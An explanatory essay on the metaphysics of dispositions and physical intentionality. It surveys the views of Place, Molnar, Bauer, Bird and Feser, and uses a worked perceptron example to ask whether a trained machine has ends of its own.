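# Directedness in Physical Powers and the Ends of Trained Computers

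## Powers, ends and trained machines: the ideas the question needs

A power, or disposition, is a property whose bearer can do or undergo something specific in suitable conditions. Salt can dissolve, a glass can shatter, and one electron can repel another. Philosophers have argued about powers since Aristotle, and part of the argument concerns how each power seems to be for a particular outcome, even if that outcome never occurs. Some philosophers liken this to the way a thought is about its object. Others see in it the older idea that things in nature act for ends whether or not they have minds. Still others think both comparisons are mistaken.

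The dispute extends to computers. People invented the arrangement of a computer's materials, such as silicon and copper, but not the powers of those materials. Training, which sets a machine's behavior with examples instead of hand-written rules, then changes part of that arrangement. If a trained machine can compute some function, is it for computing that function in its own right, or does the end belong only to the people who built and trained it? Stating this question precisely requires some vocabulary from metaphysics and a plain account of what training changes in the hardware.

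### Powers and shapes

Solubility is the standard example of a disposition. Salt has the disposition to dissolve in water. Dissolving is the manifestation of that power, or what happens when the salt exercises it, and contact with water is the stimulus. Salt is still soluble in a sealed jar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), dispositions are puzzling because nothing in an object's actual behavior seems necessary for it to have them, so objects can differ merely in what they might do.

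Shape seems different, because a round plate is round all the time and no event counts as the exercise of its roundness. Philosophers call such properties categorical, or qualities. *The Metaphysics of Powers and the 3d Account* (Bauer 2022) contrasts elasticity, which consists in the ways a thing can stretch, with circularity, which consists in just being circular.

The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. D. H. Mellor pointed out in 1974 that a conditional is true of shapes as well: if someone correctly counted the corners of a triangular thing, the result would be three. Elizabeth Prior replied that in a world with odd enough laws of nature, a person could follow the right method of counting and always get the wrong number, even though the thing was still triangular. Philosophers still disagree about what separates the two kinds of property, though they mostly agree about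 the clear cases.

In 1994, C. B. Martin used a dead electrical wire to show the trouble with identifying a power with a conditional fact, such as identifying solubility with the fact that something would dissolve in water. If the wire is connected to a device that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live, it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. A glass in thick packing presents the opposite problem, because it would not break if someone struck it, yet most people would still call it fragile. David Lewis's repair was to look for a property inside the object that would join with the stimulus to cause the outcome, provided the object kept that property for long enough. This handles the wire, which has no such property, better than the glass. Some philosophers insist that the wire with its device attached is live. They must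 then accept that an exact copy of the wire without the device is dead, so that a wire's powers depend on its surroundings.

Most everyday powers depend on other properties or parts. A glass shatters because of the way its molecules bond, and salt dissolves because of the charges on its ions and on the water molecules around them. A basic power would not depend on any further properties or parts of its bearer. The usual candidate is electric charge. A sock clings to a shirt out of the dryer because electrons have been displaced, but as far as experiments show, an electron has no parts whose arrangement could explain its own power to attract and repel. Several philosophers infer that charge is a basic power.

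Neil Williams objects to the inference. If the electron has no parts, its powers do not rest on parts, but they could still rest on some categorical property of the electron as a whole. Physicists describe particles by their dispositions, he argues, because the only way to investigate a particle is to bombard it and watch how it reacts. So whether any power is basic remains open. This matters for what follows because a derived power, such as solubility, might get its apparent direction from the things it derives from, whereas a basic power has no such source.

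Someone who believes in basic powers need not hold that every basic property is a power. O'Connor (2004), in *Powers*, a review of the metaphysician George Molnar's book of the same name, reports that Molnar took powers to be irreducible but also recognized basic properties that are not powers, chiefly location and orientation in space and time. On Molnar's view, distance affects how strongly two charges attract each other only because the power of charge is sensitive to distance.

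### Thoughts and their objects

A power is directed when it is for one kind of manifestation rather than others, whether or not that manifestation ever occurs. The word rests on a comparison with the mind. In philosophy, intentionality is the "aboutness" of thoughts and signs, the way they represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. A child's hope for snow is about snow even if none falls that winter.

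The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing intentionality with two similar words, "intention" and "intensionality". An intention, in the ordinary sense, is only one of the many mental states that have intentionality. Beliefs, fears and hatreds have it too, and a fear can be about a storm without being intended. Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of sentences whose truth value can change when one name for a thing is replaced by another. For example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. If Ava thinks they are two planets, "Ava believes Hesperus is shining" may be true while "Ava believes Phosphorus is shining" is false.

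Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in an 1874 book on psychology. He claimed that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are directed toward an object: "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." Later philosophers summarized this view by calling intentionality the mark of the mental. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano observed that if one thing is larger than another, both must exist, but if someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist and the thing thought of need not. He therefore suspected that thinking of an object is not strictly a relation to it but only resembles one.

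An unused power is similar, since salt that never dissolves is still disposed to dissolve. Philosophers who take this resemblance at face value defend physical intentionality, the thesis that non-mental powers have the marks of intentionality, such as being directed at something that may never exist. They accept Brentano's description of directedness but reject his claim that only minds have it.

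### Ends, with and without minds

Brentano credited the notion to the scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities, who worked in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. That tradition has its own account of what it is for a thing to be directed at an outcome, and the account starts from explanation in general. Aristotle, in *Physics*, distinguishes four kinds of cause, which are in effect four kinds of answer to the question "why?". A wooden bed can illustrate them all:

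- the material cause is what the bed consists of, the wood;
- the formal cause is its shape or design, what makes it a bed and not a table;
- the efficient cause is the source of the change that produced it, the carpenter;
- the final cause is what it is for, sleeping.

Aristotle's own example of a final cause is health, which is why a person goes for walks.

Carpenters and walkers have ends, and finality is the broader scholastic idea that whatever acts is ordered to an end, with or without a mind. The contemporary American philosopher Edward Feser defends this idea. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, he holds that the phosphorus in a match head is directed toward flame and heat, although phosphorus is aware of nothing. He also does not require that the end benefit anything. A kidney serves the good of a body, but phosphorus need not serve anything in that way to be directed at fire.

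A thing has a natural end if the end belongs to it because of what it is, and an imposed end if someone made, arranged or used it for that end. Feser illustrates both with Tarzan's hammock. A liana vine by nature tends to take in water and grow in a certain way, and does so when nothing prevents it. When Tarzan ties several vines into a hammock, the hammock is for lying in, but the vines have no tendency of their own to serve as a bed. Feser traces the difference to form. The vine has a substantial form, which makes it a single natural substance with powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. The hammock has only an accidental form, an arrangement of things that already existed, which adds no irreducible power.

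Aristotle contrasts natural things, which have within themselves a source of motion and rest, with things like beds and coats, which have none as products of craft. He cites Antiphon's remark that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, wood would come up and not a bed. But Aristotle adds that a bed does have an inner tendency to change in so far as it consists of wood or earth. A bed pushed off a balcony falls as any heavy object would. An artifact thus has natural tendencies through its materials, whatever one concludes about the artifact itself.

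He also warns that a source of change "within" a thing must belong to it in virtue of what it is. When a doctor cures himself, the source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. An inner source of change is therefore not enough for a natural end. The same caution applies to a computer that runs the program that trains it.

### What training changes in a machine

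A computer chip consists largely of transistors, which are switches without moving parts. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two through a strip of silicon. In the most common type, raising the gate voltage above a threshold, typically a few tenths of a volt, draws enough electrons into the strip for it to conduct. Below the threshold, almost no current flows. A transistor therefore has a power to conduct, with the gate voltage as its stimulus and the current as its manifestation. The gate voltage produces the current through the attraction between opposite charges, which is the most popular candidate for a basic power.

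Engineers connect transistors so that the voltage at one point depends on the voltages at others, and they count a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Four transistors are enough for a circuit whose output is low only when both of its inputs are high. A chip can combine many such circuits to add, multiply and compare numbers.

The numbers are also stored physically. The main memory of most computers holds each binary digit, or bit, as charge on a tiny capacitor, which is two conductors separated by an insulator. The charge leaks away, so a circuit reads and rewrites every capacitor many times a second. Some other kinds of memory trap charge for years, and others hold each bit as a steady voltage in a small loop of transistors.

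A neural network is a large collection of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Physically, training changes which capacitors hold charge.

A single unit with two inputs shows the whole process. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit stores two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a third number b, the bias, which shifts the point at which it switches. Its output is 1 when

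w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. Start with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. The sum is then positive only if both inputs are 1, so the unit computes the logical function AND. Someone now wants it to compute OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1.

The perceptron rule, a training procedure from the late 1950s, works by correcting errors. Present an input together with the target, the output the trainer wants. Subtract the actual output from the target. Multiply this error by a step size, the learning rate, and add the result to the bias. Then add to each weight the same quantity times that weight's input. Let the learning rate be 1, the input (1, 0) and the target 1. The unit's sum is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its output is 0 and the error is 1. The updates are:

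- w₁ = 1 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 2
- w₂ = 1 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 1
- b = −1.5 + 1 × 1 = −0.5

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum before: x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Output before | Sum after: 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

One correction has turned AND into OR. The trainer presented only (1, 0), but the output for (0, 1) also changed, because the bias is part of every sum. If the trainer had presented (0, 1) instead, the weights would have become 1 and 2 with the same bias of −0.5, and the unit would still have computed OR. The learned behavior, meaning the input-output behavior a machine has after training has set its weights, is the same in both cases, though the stored numbers differ.

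The change in the hardware is just as small. Suppose the memory stores each number as a count of halves in four bits, and a charged capacitor represents a 1 bit. The count is written in two's complement, the usual binary notation for numbers that may be negative.

| Number | Before | Bits before | After | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0010 | 2 | 0100 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0010 | 1 | 0010 |
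| b | −1.5 | 1101 | −0.5 | 1111 |

Training has added charge to two of the twelve capacitors and removed it from one. Nothing else about the device has changed. The silicon conducts under the same conditions as before, and each electron still attracts and repels in the same way. A real network has far more weights, often billions, with more bits in each, and its training usually follows a more complex rule that adjusts all the weights in small steps. The physical result is of the same kind, a new distribution of charge over the same materials.

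Even so, the unit's output would now go high if someone applied the voltages for (1, 0), which it would not have done before. If a technician rewrote the weights of an untrained AND unit whenever anyone was about to apply an input, that unit would also give the outputs of OR, but only because of the technician, just as Martin's dead wire would conduct only because of the device. The trained unit needs no technician because the charges that account for its outputs are already in it.

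### The question in two steps

Whether the trained unit has an end of its own depends on two questions. Are the basic dispositions of its materials, such as the electron's power to repel, directed at anything? If they are, does that directedness make OR an end of the device, or is OR an end only for the person who chose the target? Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second, because the electrons had the same powers when the unit computed AND. If their directedness does make OR an end of the device, it must do so through the charges' current positions.

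In *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, Bauer (2022) broadly agrees with Molnar and the British philosopher U. T. Place that powers are intentional properties, arguing that they share the relevant marks of intentionality with mental states. David Armstrong denied that properties point beyond themselves to their possible effects, and explained talk of powers by categorical properties together with laws of nature. Some philosophers accept powers but reject the comparison with thought, arguing that salt neither aims at dissolving nor strives for it. Feser and others in the scholastic tradition hold that natural things are directed at ends because of what they are, most of them without any awareness. Feser holds that a computer, like the hammock, gets its ends from the people who make and use it. The opposing view is that a trained machine has real dispositions of its own, which it would keep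 if its makers forgot what they had trained it for.

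## The case that every disposition is directed at something

Philosophers who think that physical powers are directed at their manifestations usually begin with the mind. After Brentano, several authors tried to define intentionality so that only mental states would have it. Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, tested the usual definitions on lifeless objects. Every definition failed, because for each supposed mark of the mental they found a physical disposition that had it too.

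They kept Brentano's assumption that only minds have intentionality, so they concluded that a mark solubility shares cannot be a mark of intentionality. They called the alternative "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has something mental about it, and asked for a better mark. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He reasoned that "intentionality" is a technical term, and that a technical term means whatever its accepted criteria pick out. If a pane of glass meets the criteria, then Brentano was wrong to limit intentionality to minds.

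So part of the dispute is about a word. Martin and Pfeifer could accept everything Place says about glass and still refuse to call what he describes intentionality. But a brittle pane resembles a wish whatever we call the resemblance, and how closely depends on the marks of intentionality the two share.

### Five marks and a pane of glass

Martin and Pfeifer chose a different physical example for each mark, and some of the examples are contrived. Place applied all five marks to the same two cases, Joe's wish to eat an apple and the brittleness of a pane of glass.

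Brentano's own mark of directedness is that the object of the state need not exist. Joe can want to eat an apple and never eat one, and a pane of glass can be liable to break and never break, perhaps because it melts in a fire first. Place adds that the object in both cases is an event that has not happened yet, since Joe would have no reason to want to eat an apple he had already eaten.

In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated this mark as a test for sentences, which requires that neither the sentence nor its denial imply that the object exists or that it doesn't. The denial causes some trouble, because if someone is unable to visit India, it follows that the visit will not take place. Place (1999) notes this in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality* and replies that knowledge behaves the same way, since if Joe does not know the answer to a question, it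 follows that he will not supply it.

Chisholm's restatement left out directedness itself, which the American philosopher John Searle later made central again. One cannot identify Jake's mental state without mentioning its object. His fear of lions differs from a fear of heights because it is directed at lions. Martin and Pfeifer's physical counterpart is solubility in aqua regia, a mixture of acids that dissolves gold. One cannot identify this solubility without mentioning aqua regia. In the same way, brittleness differs from a disposition to melt only because it is a disposition to break.

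Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, contributed the mark of indeterminacy in 1965. A woman means to put a book down on the table, but not in any particular place on it, although the book must land in some particular place. Joe wants an apple of no particular size, though any apple he eats will have a definite size. The pane is likewise liable to break, but not at any particular moment or into any particular number of pieces, though when it breaks it will do so at a definite moment and into a definite number of pieces.

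The other two marks come from the way people report mental states. A report of a hope often contains a whole sentence, and the report can be true whether or not that sentence is. "I hope that it will rain tomorrow" can be true even if it doesn't rain. Martin and Pfeifer compare this to a machine that can affect the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. The machine may have that ability and stay switched off. To put a whole sentence in the report about the pane, Place had to write "It is liable to be true that the pane of glass breaks", which nobody would say. But "Joe wants it to be true that he eats an apple" is hardly better.

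The last mark is referential opacity, which the Hesperus and Phosphorus example illustrates. Chisholm needed it because nobody can know something false or see something that is not there, so knowing and seeing do not meet the other tests. In his example, most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

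Martin and Pfeifer's physical example is an acid that can turn a strip of litmus paper into the only pink object at a certain location. The only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass, but it does not follow that the acid could turn the paper into the only object there with that mass. Place repeatedly tried to build a case of this kind for the pane of glass, and he credits the philosopher Mark Sainsbury with convincing him that none of his attempts worked.

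### Features of states and features of sentences

Place explains the uneven result by sorting the marks with William Kneale's 1968 distinction between intentionality, which belongs to states, and intensionality with an s, which belongs to expressions. The possible absence of the object, directedness and indeterminacy are features of states, and Place finds all three in every disposition. He regards them as aspects of one principle: a disposition is directed at the coming about of something that does not yet exist, may never exist, and has no exact form until it exists. He also holds that every state that fits this principle is a disposition, including every mental state, so he calls intentionality the mark of the dispositional.

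The other two marks, the embedded sentence and referential opacity, are features of language. Place discards the embedded sentence as a test because it needs awkward rewording and leaves out knowledge. He explains opacity as an effect of quotation, and his best evidence comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Suppose Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a man who does not know that Victor is the Bishop, it would be wrong to report that he is pleased that the Bishop has returned. If Joe is a dog, the same report is acceptable. The dog's pleasure is as much directed at Victor as the man's, so the opacity cannot come from directedness. It comes from the listener's assumption that the man himself might use the words in the report.

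This explains the dog well, but opacity still depends partly on the mind, because only a creature that can think of Victor under one description and not another has words to quote. When asked whether opacity separates the mental from the physical, Place answers both yes and no. He no longer claims that a glass pane has everything a human belief has, but he still claims that the pane has what makes the belief directed.

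In the same paper he returns to Martin and Pfeifer's acid and denies that it is a case of opacity. When used to say what the acid could do, the phrase "the only pink object" describes a range of possible outcomes and does not refer to the actual pink strip. Replacing it with the phrase about mass therefore describes a different disposition, whereas "Tully" and "Cicero" still name the same Roman inside a report of what Philip believes.

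Place also takes from Anscombe a mark that he had missed in 1996. A man who works a pump handle may intend to replenish the water supply and, without knowing it, poison the water. "Poisoning the water" truly describes what he does but not what he intends. Similarly, "what happened when the stone struck the pane" truly describes the breaking, but not as a manifestation of brittleness. One event can have many true descriptions, and only some of them specify what the disposition is a disposition to do. Place credits the idea of testing Anscombe's marks on physical things to the Sydney philosopher John Burnheim, who did so in an unpublished paper of about 1968.

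### Directedness without representation

Molnar's *Powers* (2003) was published after his death. Its editor, Stephen Mumford, did not accept its view of directedness and had already objected, in *Intentionality and the physical* (1999), that physical intentionality has connotations of panpsychism. Molnar thinks the parallel with the mind goes further than Place allows. He finds indeterminacy in nature as well as in descriptions of powers. A radium atom has a disposition to decay within a year with a probability of about 0.04 percent, but there is no moment at which it must decay. He compares this with expecting a phone call "soon" without expecting it at an exact time.

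He also thinks that statements about physical powers can be referentially opaque. Acid can turn litmus paper red, and British pillar boxes (public mailboxes) are red. It does not follow that acid has the power to turn litmus paper the color of pillar boxes, because if the Post Office had chosen green paint, acid would still turn litmus paper red. One could make the inference valid by reading "the color of pillar boxes" as "whatever color pillar boxes happen to have here and now". Molnar replies that the same can be done for beliefs. If we read a report of a belief about George Eliot as concerning the person who happens to bear that name, we can replace "George Eliot" with her real name, "Mary Ann Evans".

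For Molnar, the power to turn litmus red is a real property of the acid. The phrase "power to turn litmus the color of pillar boxes" corresponds to no single power. It applies to acid partly because acid can turn litmus red and partly because the Post Office chose to paint pillar boxes red.

Martin and Pfeifer had begun to develop the better mark they were calling for. A thought can be about one individual and not about anything exactly like it, whereas water that can dissolve one lump of salt can dissolve any similar lump. They explained the difference by perception: a person meets an object, and the memory traces of that meeting tie later thoughts to it. Molnar answers with an imagined palm-print reader that has programmed itself to recognize the owner of one palm, and not someone else with an identical print. It records detailed information about the palm and the occasion on which the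 owner presented it, and later uses those records to represent that very palm. He argues that the causal story is the same as in the human case, except that the reader is not conscious. He makes the device program itself so that nobody can dismiss the example by saying that its intentionality derives from a designer, and he adds that it would not matter if the device had come together by accident.

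Another proposal is that only minds can be directed at the impossible. A person can wish for something contradictory, but nothing has the power to bring about a contradiction. Molnar concedes this difference between wishes and powers, but observes that many mental states cannot have impossible objects either. For example, nobody can hear a note that is both above and below a given pitch. So directedness at the impossible does not set the mental as a whole apart from powers.

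If intentionality does not separate minds from matter, something else must, and Molnar chooses consciousness. This lets him avoid panpsychism, because an electron can be directed at repelling another electron without having anything mental about it.

The most serious objection is that representation is the only successful explanation of how anything can point beyond itself. A sentence or a picture points to a thing by describing or depicting it. Solubility has no content that represents dissolving, so, on this view, it cannot point to dissolving. Molnar accepts that solubility represents nothing but denies that pointing requires representation. He gives pain as an example of pointing without representation.

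Pain is mental, and Molnar argues that it is also intentional, with its felt location as its object. The location need not exist, as in phantom limb pain. It can be vague, as when a pain is felt somewhere near the elbow. Reports of it are also opaque. If there is a pain in my finger and my finger is in my mouth, it does not follow that there is a pain in my mouth.

Yet a headache, Molnar says, is the head's hurting, not a representation of the head as hurting. Nothing in the pain stands for its location the way a word stands for a thing. Pain does indicate injury, but only as an effect indicates its cause, the way spots mean measles, and the injury is not the pain's intentional object. Pain is therefore a state that everyone agrees is mental, and it is directed without representing anything. If a pain can be directed in this way, a power can be too.

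The argument depends on the claim that a pain's object is its location. Molnar's opponents, among them Michael Tye and Fred Dretske, think that pain represents damage to the body. Molnar replies that a pain cannot be wrong about an injury as a signal can. If a bell rings two minutes into a boxing round, it still means that the round is over, although it is not. If a headache turns out not to come from the sinuses, then it never meant congested sinuses. His opponents could answer that the pain misinformed the patient, but the two sides would then be disagreeing about what pain is.

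Molnar's view gives four kinds of intentional state:

| | Represents its object | Does not represent its object |
|---|---|---|
| In conscious beings | human beliefs, desires and thoughts | bodily sensations |
| In things without consciousness | the memory and calculations of robots | physical powers |

Molnar treats directedness in powers as a primitive, an idea that his theory uses to explain others but does not define.

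### Bauer's powers that represent

In his 2022 book *Causal Powers and the Intentionality Continuum*, Bauer imagines a world from which everything has vanished except one power, such as an electron's charge with nothing left to attract or repel. Many accounts, which Bauer calls networking accounts, explain a power entirely by its connections to stimuli, manifestations and other powers. He thinks they can't explain what the lone power is like, so he looks for an account of it "from the inside".

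Bauer lists ten marks of intentionality and treats three as essential: directedness, the possible absence of the object, and indeterminacy. Place finds the same three in every disposition. The other seven include referential opacity, directedness at a unique individual or at the impossible, and direction of fit. Direction of fit is the difference between a belief, which ought to match the world, and a desire, which is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Bauer does not require a power to have any of these seven, but he thinks that asking whether powers have them shows more of what powers are like.

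Bauer disagrees with Molnar about representation. He accepts the claim of Molnar's objector that directedness is always representational, but instead of inferring that powers are not directed, he infers that they represent. On his view, an electron represents its possible acceleration, somewhat as a desire for chocolate represents chocolate that the person may never get. He adds that a power carries information about what it would do in various circumstances. His account is called "3d" because it holds that dispositions consist of directedness and data.

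The comparison with desire helps Bauer avoid saying that an electron that never accelerates has made a mistake, which would be strange. Someone who wants chocolate and never gets it has not made a mistake by wanting it, so a state can represent something that never comes about without being in error. A harder question is whether the information an electron carries explains anything. If that information is just the fact that the electron would accelerate in a given field, then Bauer has redescribed Molnar's primitive without explaining it.

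Bauer is also less worried than Molnar that the view leads to panpsychism. He believes that intentionality exists in degrees throughout nature, from particles to living things to minds. He accepts the consequence, which he calls panintentionality and describes as a mild form of panpsychism. He counts this continuity in nature in the theory's favor, because the intentionality of thought is less mysterious if simpler things already have something like it.

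### Powers with nothing underneath

The argument so far applies to any disposition, including ones like brittleness, whose directedness might derive from whatever underlies them. This would matter more in the electron's case. If its power rests on a property that is not a power, then its directedness may be only a way of talking about that property and the laws of nature.

Molnar therefore considers whether every power needs a ground, meaning a distinct property that accounts for it. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson had argued in 1982 that it does. For dispositions that never fail, they suppose that someone strikes a fragile glass in a deterministic world. The glass breaks, since otherwise it was not fragile. Given determinism, some sufficient condition must have caused the breaking, and the property that combined with the blow to cause it is the ground of the fragility.

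Molnar points out that a condition sufficient for a glass to break will include much that is outside the glass, such as the absence of packing around it. If all of that belongs to the ground of the glass's fragility, then wrapping the glass makes it less fragile, which is absurd. Counting only the part of the cause inside the glass avoids this problem, but determinism does not guarantee that every effect has a cause with such a part, so the argument would no longer prove that every disposition has a ground.

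He then argues that some powers have none, namely those of particles without structure. More powerful experiments might still reveal parts inside the electron, as they did inside the atom, but Molnar thought the evidence by the late 1990s was against this. If the old pattern had held, new structure should have appeared at energies more than a hundred thousand times lower than those experimenters had already used. The top quark, about as heavy as an atom of gold, still behaved like a point. And even if particles had ever smaller parts without end, that would show only that powers rest on further powers.

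The philosopher Rom Harré suggested that a particle's powers might rest on properties of the whole universe. He modeled this on Ernst Mach's theory of mass, in which a body's resistance to acceleration consists in the accelerations that bodies induce in one another. Molnar replies that a body must then have the power to induce accelerations, so there is still a power at the most basic level.

Neil Williams's suggestion that the electron's charge could rest on a categorical property of the whole electron is harder to refute. Molnar asks what that property is like. Physics defines charge entirely by what charged things do, and nobody has any other access to it. Molnar infers that anyone who believes in the hidden categorical property must describe it without giving it features that physics does not recognize. Williams can reply that experiments revealing only effects would yield the same description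 of charge whether or not the property existed. Molnar's case rests on the principle that one should not believe in a property about which there is nothing to say. That is a good reason to prefer basic powers, but it does not prove that they exist.

### The powers of whole things

A trained machine is a large arrangement of parts, so its learned behavior cannot be a basic power in this sense, only what Molnar calls a derivative one. A whole has a derivative power if having it depends on the powers of the parts and on special physical relations between them, such as the bonds between molecules. These relations typically involve a transfer of energy. Malleability, elasticity and the ability to conduct heat are the kind of examples he gives.

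Molnar claims that if the parts of a thing would produce a certain outcome by exercising their powers together in the right relations, then the power of the whole has the same intentional object as the jointly exercised powers of the parts. Since he identifies a power by its object, he concludes that the two are identical. Salt's solubility is real, and it is directed at dissolving, but it is not something salt has in addition to what its ions can do together.

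It is harder to explain what powers are directed at when they act together. A sodium ion's charge is a power to attract and repel. On its own, that power is not directed at dissolving, and the ion would attract and repel in the same way in a nerve cell. Salt dissolves only when the ions in a crystal and molecules of water stand in certain relations. So the relations help to settle what the joint power is directed at. For Molnar, though, the relations themselves need not be directed at anything, because he does not count location and orientation as powers.

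Bauer could describe the case differently. He is confident that every basic property is a power, and a little less confident that every property is. On the broader view, any property that a change of arrangement alters would also be a power.

### From particles to OR

The unit that learned OR fits Molnar's definition. On his account, training gave it a derivative power to output a high voltage when either input is high. The power is directed at that voltage even if nobody ever switches the unit on. Training left the electrons' own powers the same and changed the object of their joint power by changing the relations among them.

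Place would probably have distinguished a further kind of directedness, which he attributes to the many devices, such as thermostats, that detect deviations from a set outcome and correct them, but not to a falling stone. He holds that a thermostat does this only for a goal that its designer selects. Until recently, he wrote in 1996, only animals could select goals for themselves. The perceptron rule also corrects deviations, and the trainer supplies the target. Once training is over, the unit corrects nothing and has only the simpler kind of directedness that a pane of glass has.

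That simpler directedness is at a voltage, but OR is a function of 1s and 0s, and engineers decided to count a high voltage as 1. By Molnar's treatment of the pillar boxes, the unit really has the power to give a high voltage under certain conditions, while "the power to output 1 when at least one input is 1" may be a phrase that fits the unit partly because of its powers and partly because of that decision. His table lists robots' calculations among things that represent without consciousness, so he did not think that machines are limited to the directedness of charge. But on his account, a derivative power gets its objects from the joint powers of the parts, and this does not explain how an arrangement of parts that represent nothing comes to represent 1s and 0s.

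Bauer's particles represent something, so he does not need to explain how representation begins. But they represent their own possible manifestations, such as accelerating in a field, so a person can accept every argument that electrons are directed at something and still doubt that the unit is directed at OR.

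## The case that dispositions are not directed

Some philosophers doubt that an electron is directed at anything. Alexander Bird thinks that the basic properties of physics are all powers, and Stephen Mumford wrote a book defending the reality of dispositions. Both accept that salt is soluble and object only to likening its solubility to a thought. David Armstrong went further and denied that any property is irreducibly dispositional. If he is right, nothing in matter could be directed at a manifestation.

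### Striving and panpsychism

Mumford argues against Place that physical intentionality invites panpsychism, and that a different account has the same advantages without that risk. The worry about panpsychism comes from taking the vocabulary of directedness literally. Oderberg (2016), in *Finality revived*, reports that Mumford asks questions such as whether a soluble substance strives to dissolve or a fragile vase aims to break, and expects the answer to be no. Bird similarly objects that directedness is clear enough in agents, because they strive to bring things about, but striving requires a concept of the goal and a plan for reaching it. Salt has neither, so he thinks directedness is "ill-defined" outside agency.

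The panpsychism charge depends on the premises that powers are directed and that whatever is directed is mental. Together they imply that salt, which has the power to dissolve, has something mental about it. Mumford avoids this conclusion by giving up the first premise. Molnar replies that the second premise is Brentano's thesis, the claim in dispute, so the objection is circular.

He is right about that, but he also admits that the charge has a serious point, because anyone who rejects Brentano's way of separating minds from matter needs to offer a replacement. Molnar chooses consciousness by elimination, since he thinks philosophers have made only one other serious proposal, and he concedes that this choice has difficulties. An obvious one is unconscious belief, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Molnar suggests starting from Galen Strawson's definition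 of a mental being as one whose present state makes it capable of experience. The sleeper probably counts, but the definition does not explain why her belief about Paris is mental and her digestion is not.

Bird's requirement is too strict even for minds. Someone who fears lions or thinks of Napoleon need not have a plan or strive for anything, yet fears and thoughts are standard examples of intentional states. Bird has described what it takes to intend something, which is only one kind of intentionality. He can still fairly ask what salt's directedness consists of, if not striving.

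Some philosophers find panpsychism acceptable. Bauer accepts a mild form of it, and Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, argues that the only fundamentally dispositional properties we know are conscious experiences, especially those of agency, intention and motivation. Her argument is harder for Molnar to answer than Mumford's because it does not depend on Brentano's thesis. If a feeling such as the effort of lifting a box is our only acquaintance with a basic power, we may have no idea what such a power would be like without a mind. Molnar could reply that physicists describe charge without mentioning effort, but they describe what charge does, which leaves Mørch's question about its nature unanswered.

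### Where thoughts come from

Bird proposes two marks of intentionality beyond the standard ones that Place and Molnar tested, and argues that dispositions have neither. One is that thoughts are extrinsic, meaning that they depend on things outside the thinker. In the best-known example, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1975, the lakes on another planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there whose brain works exactly like yours would be thinking of that liquid when she thought "water is refreshing", while you would be thinking of H₂O. The solubility of a grain of salt doesn't seem to depend on its surroundings in this way, since an exact copy would be soluble on either planet.

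Bauer (2016) replies in *Physical Intentionality, Extrinsicness, and the Direction of Causation* that "extrinsic" can mean two things, and that dispositions closely resemble thoughts in both senses. In his later book, he describes the mark as having an object that is extrinsic to the directed state. Dispositions have this mark. For example, dissolving is not part of being soluble.

Powers depend on their surroundings less clearly than thoughts do in Putnam's example. A key loses its power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same. But Molnar holds that powers are intrinsic to the things that have them, and an electron's charge does not seem to depend on its neighbors in this way. The parallel with thought is therefore weakest for basic powers. This would count against their directedness only if every thought depended on the thinker's surroundings,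 and it is hard to see how the thought that seven is a prime number does.

Bird also argues that thoughts and dispositions differ in the direction of causation. A tree causes the person looking at it to think about it, whereas a pane's brittleness helps to cause the breaking it is supposedly directed at. Bauer answers that Bird overlooks complications in both thoughts and dispositions. One of these appears in Place's comparison, where Joe's wish to eat an apple comes before the eating and helps to cause it, just as brittleness does with breaking. So Bird has identified a real difference between powers and perceptions, but it does not hold between powers and wants, which are what Place compared.

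Bauer thinks neither mark is essential to intentionality, but he takes both to reveal something about powers. A more cautious defender of directedness could drop the word "intentionality" and grant Bird every difference he mentions. She could still hold that brittleness is for breaking and not for melting. Panpsychism and the causes of thoughts would be irrelevant to that claim, but she would have to explain what "for" means.

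### A wire that changes when someone tests it

Perhaps saying that brittleness is for breaking just means that the pane would break if something struck it. If so, directedness is harmless, because nothing in the pane has to point anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such conditionals as the traditional way of telling dispositions from categorical properties, since "fragile" entails a conditional about what would happen and "triangular" does not. It traces the modern form of this approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s.

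Martin's dead wire is the standard counterexample. The wire has no disposition to conduct, but a device attached to it, which he called an electro-fink, makes the conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, it would conduct" true. A reversed device, attached to a live wire, makes the wire go dead on any contact. This wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false. As Schrenk (2010) puts it in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

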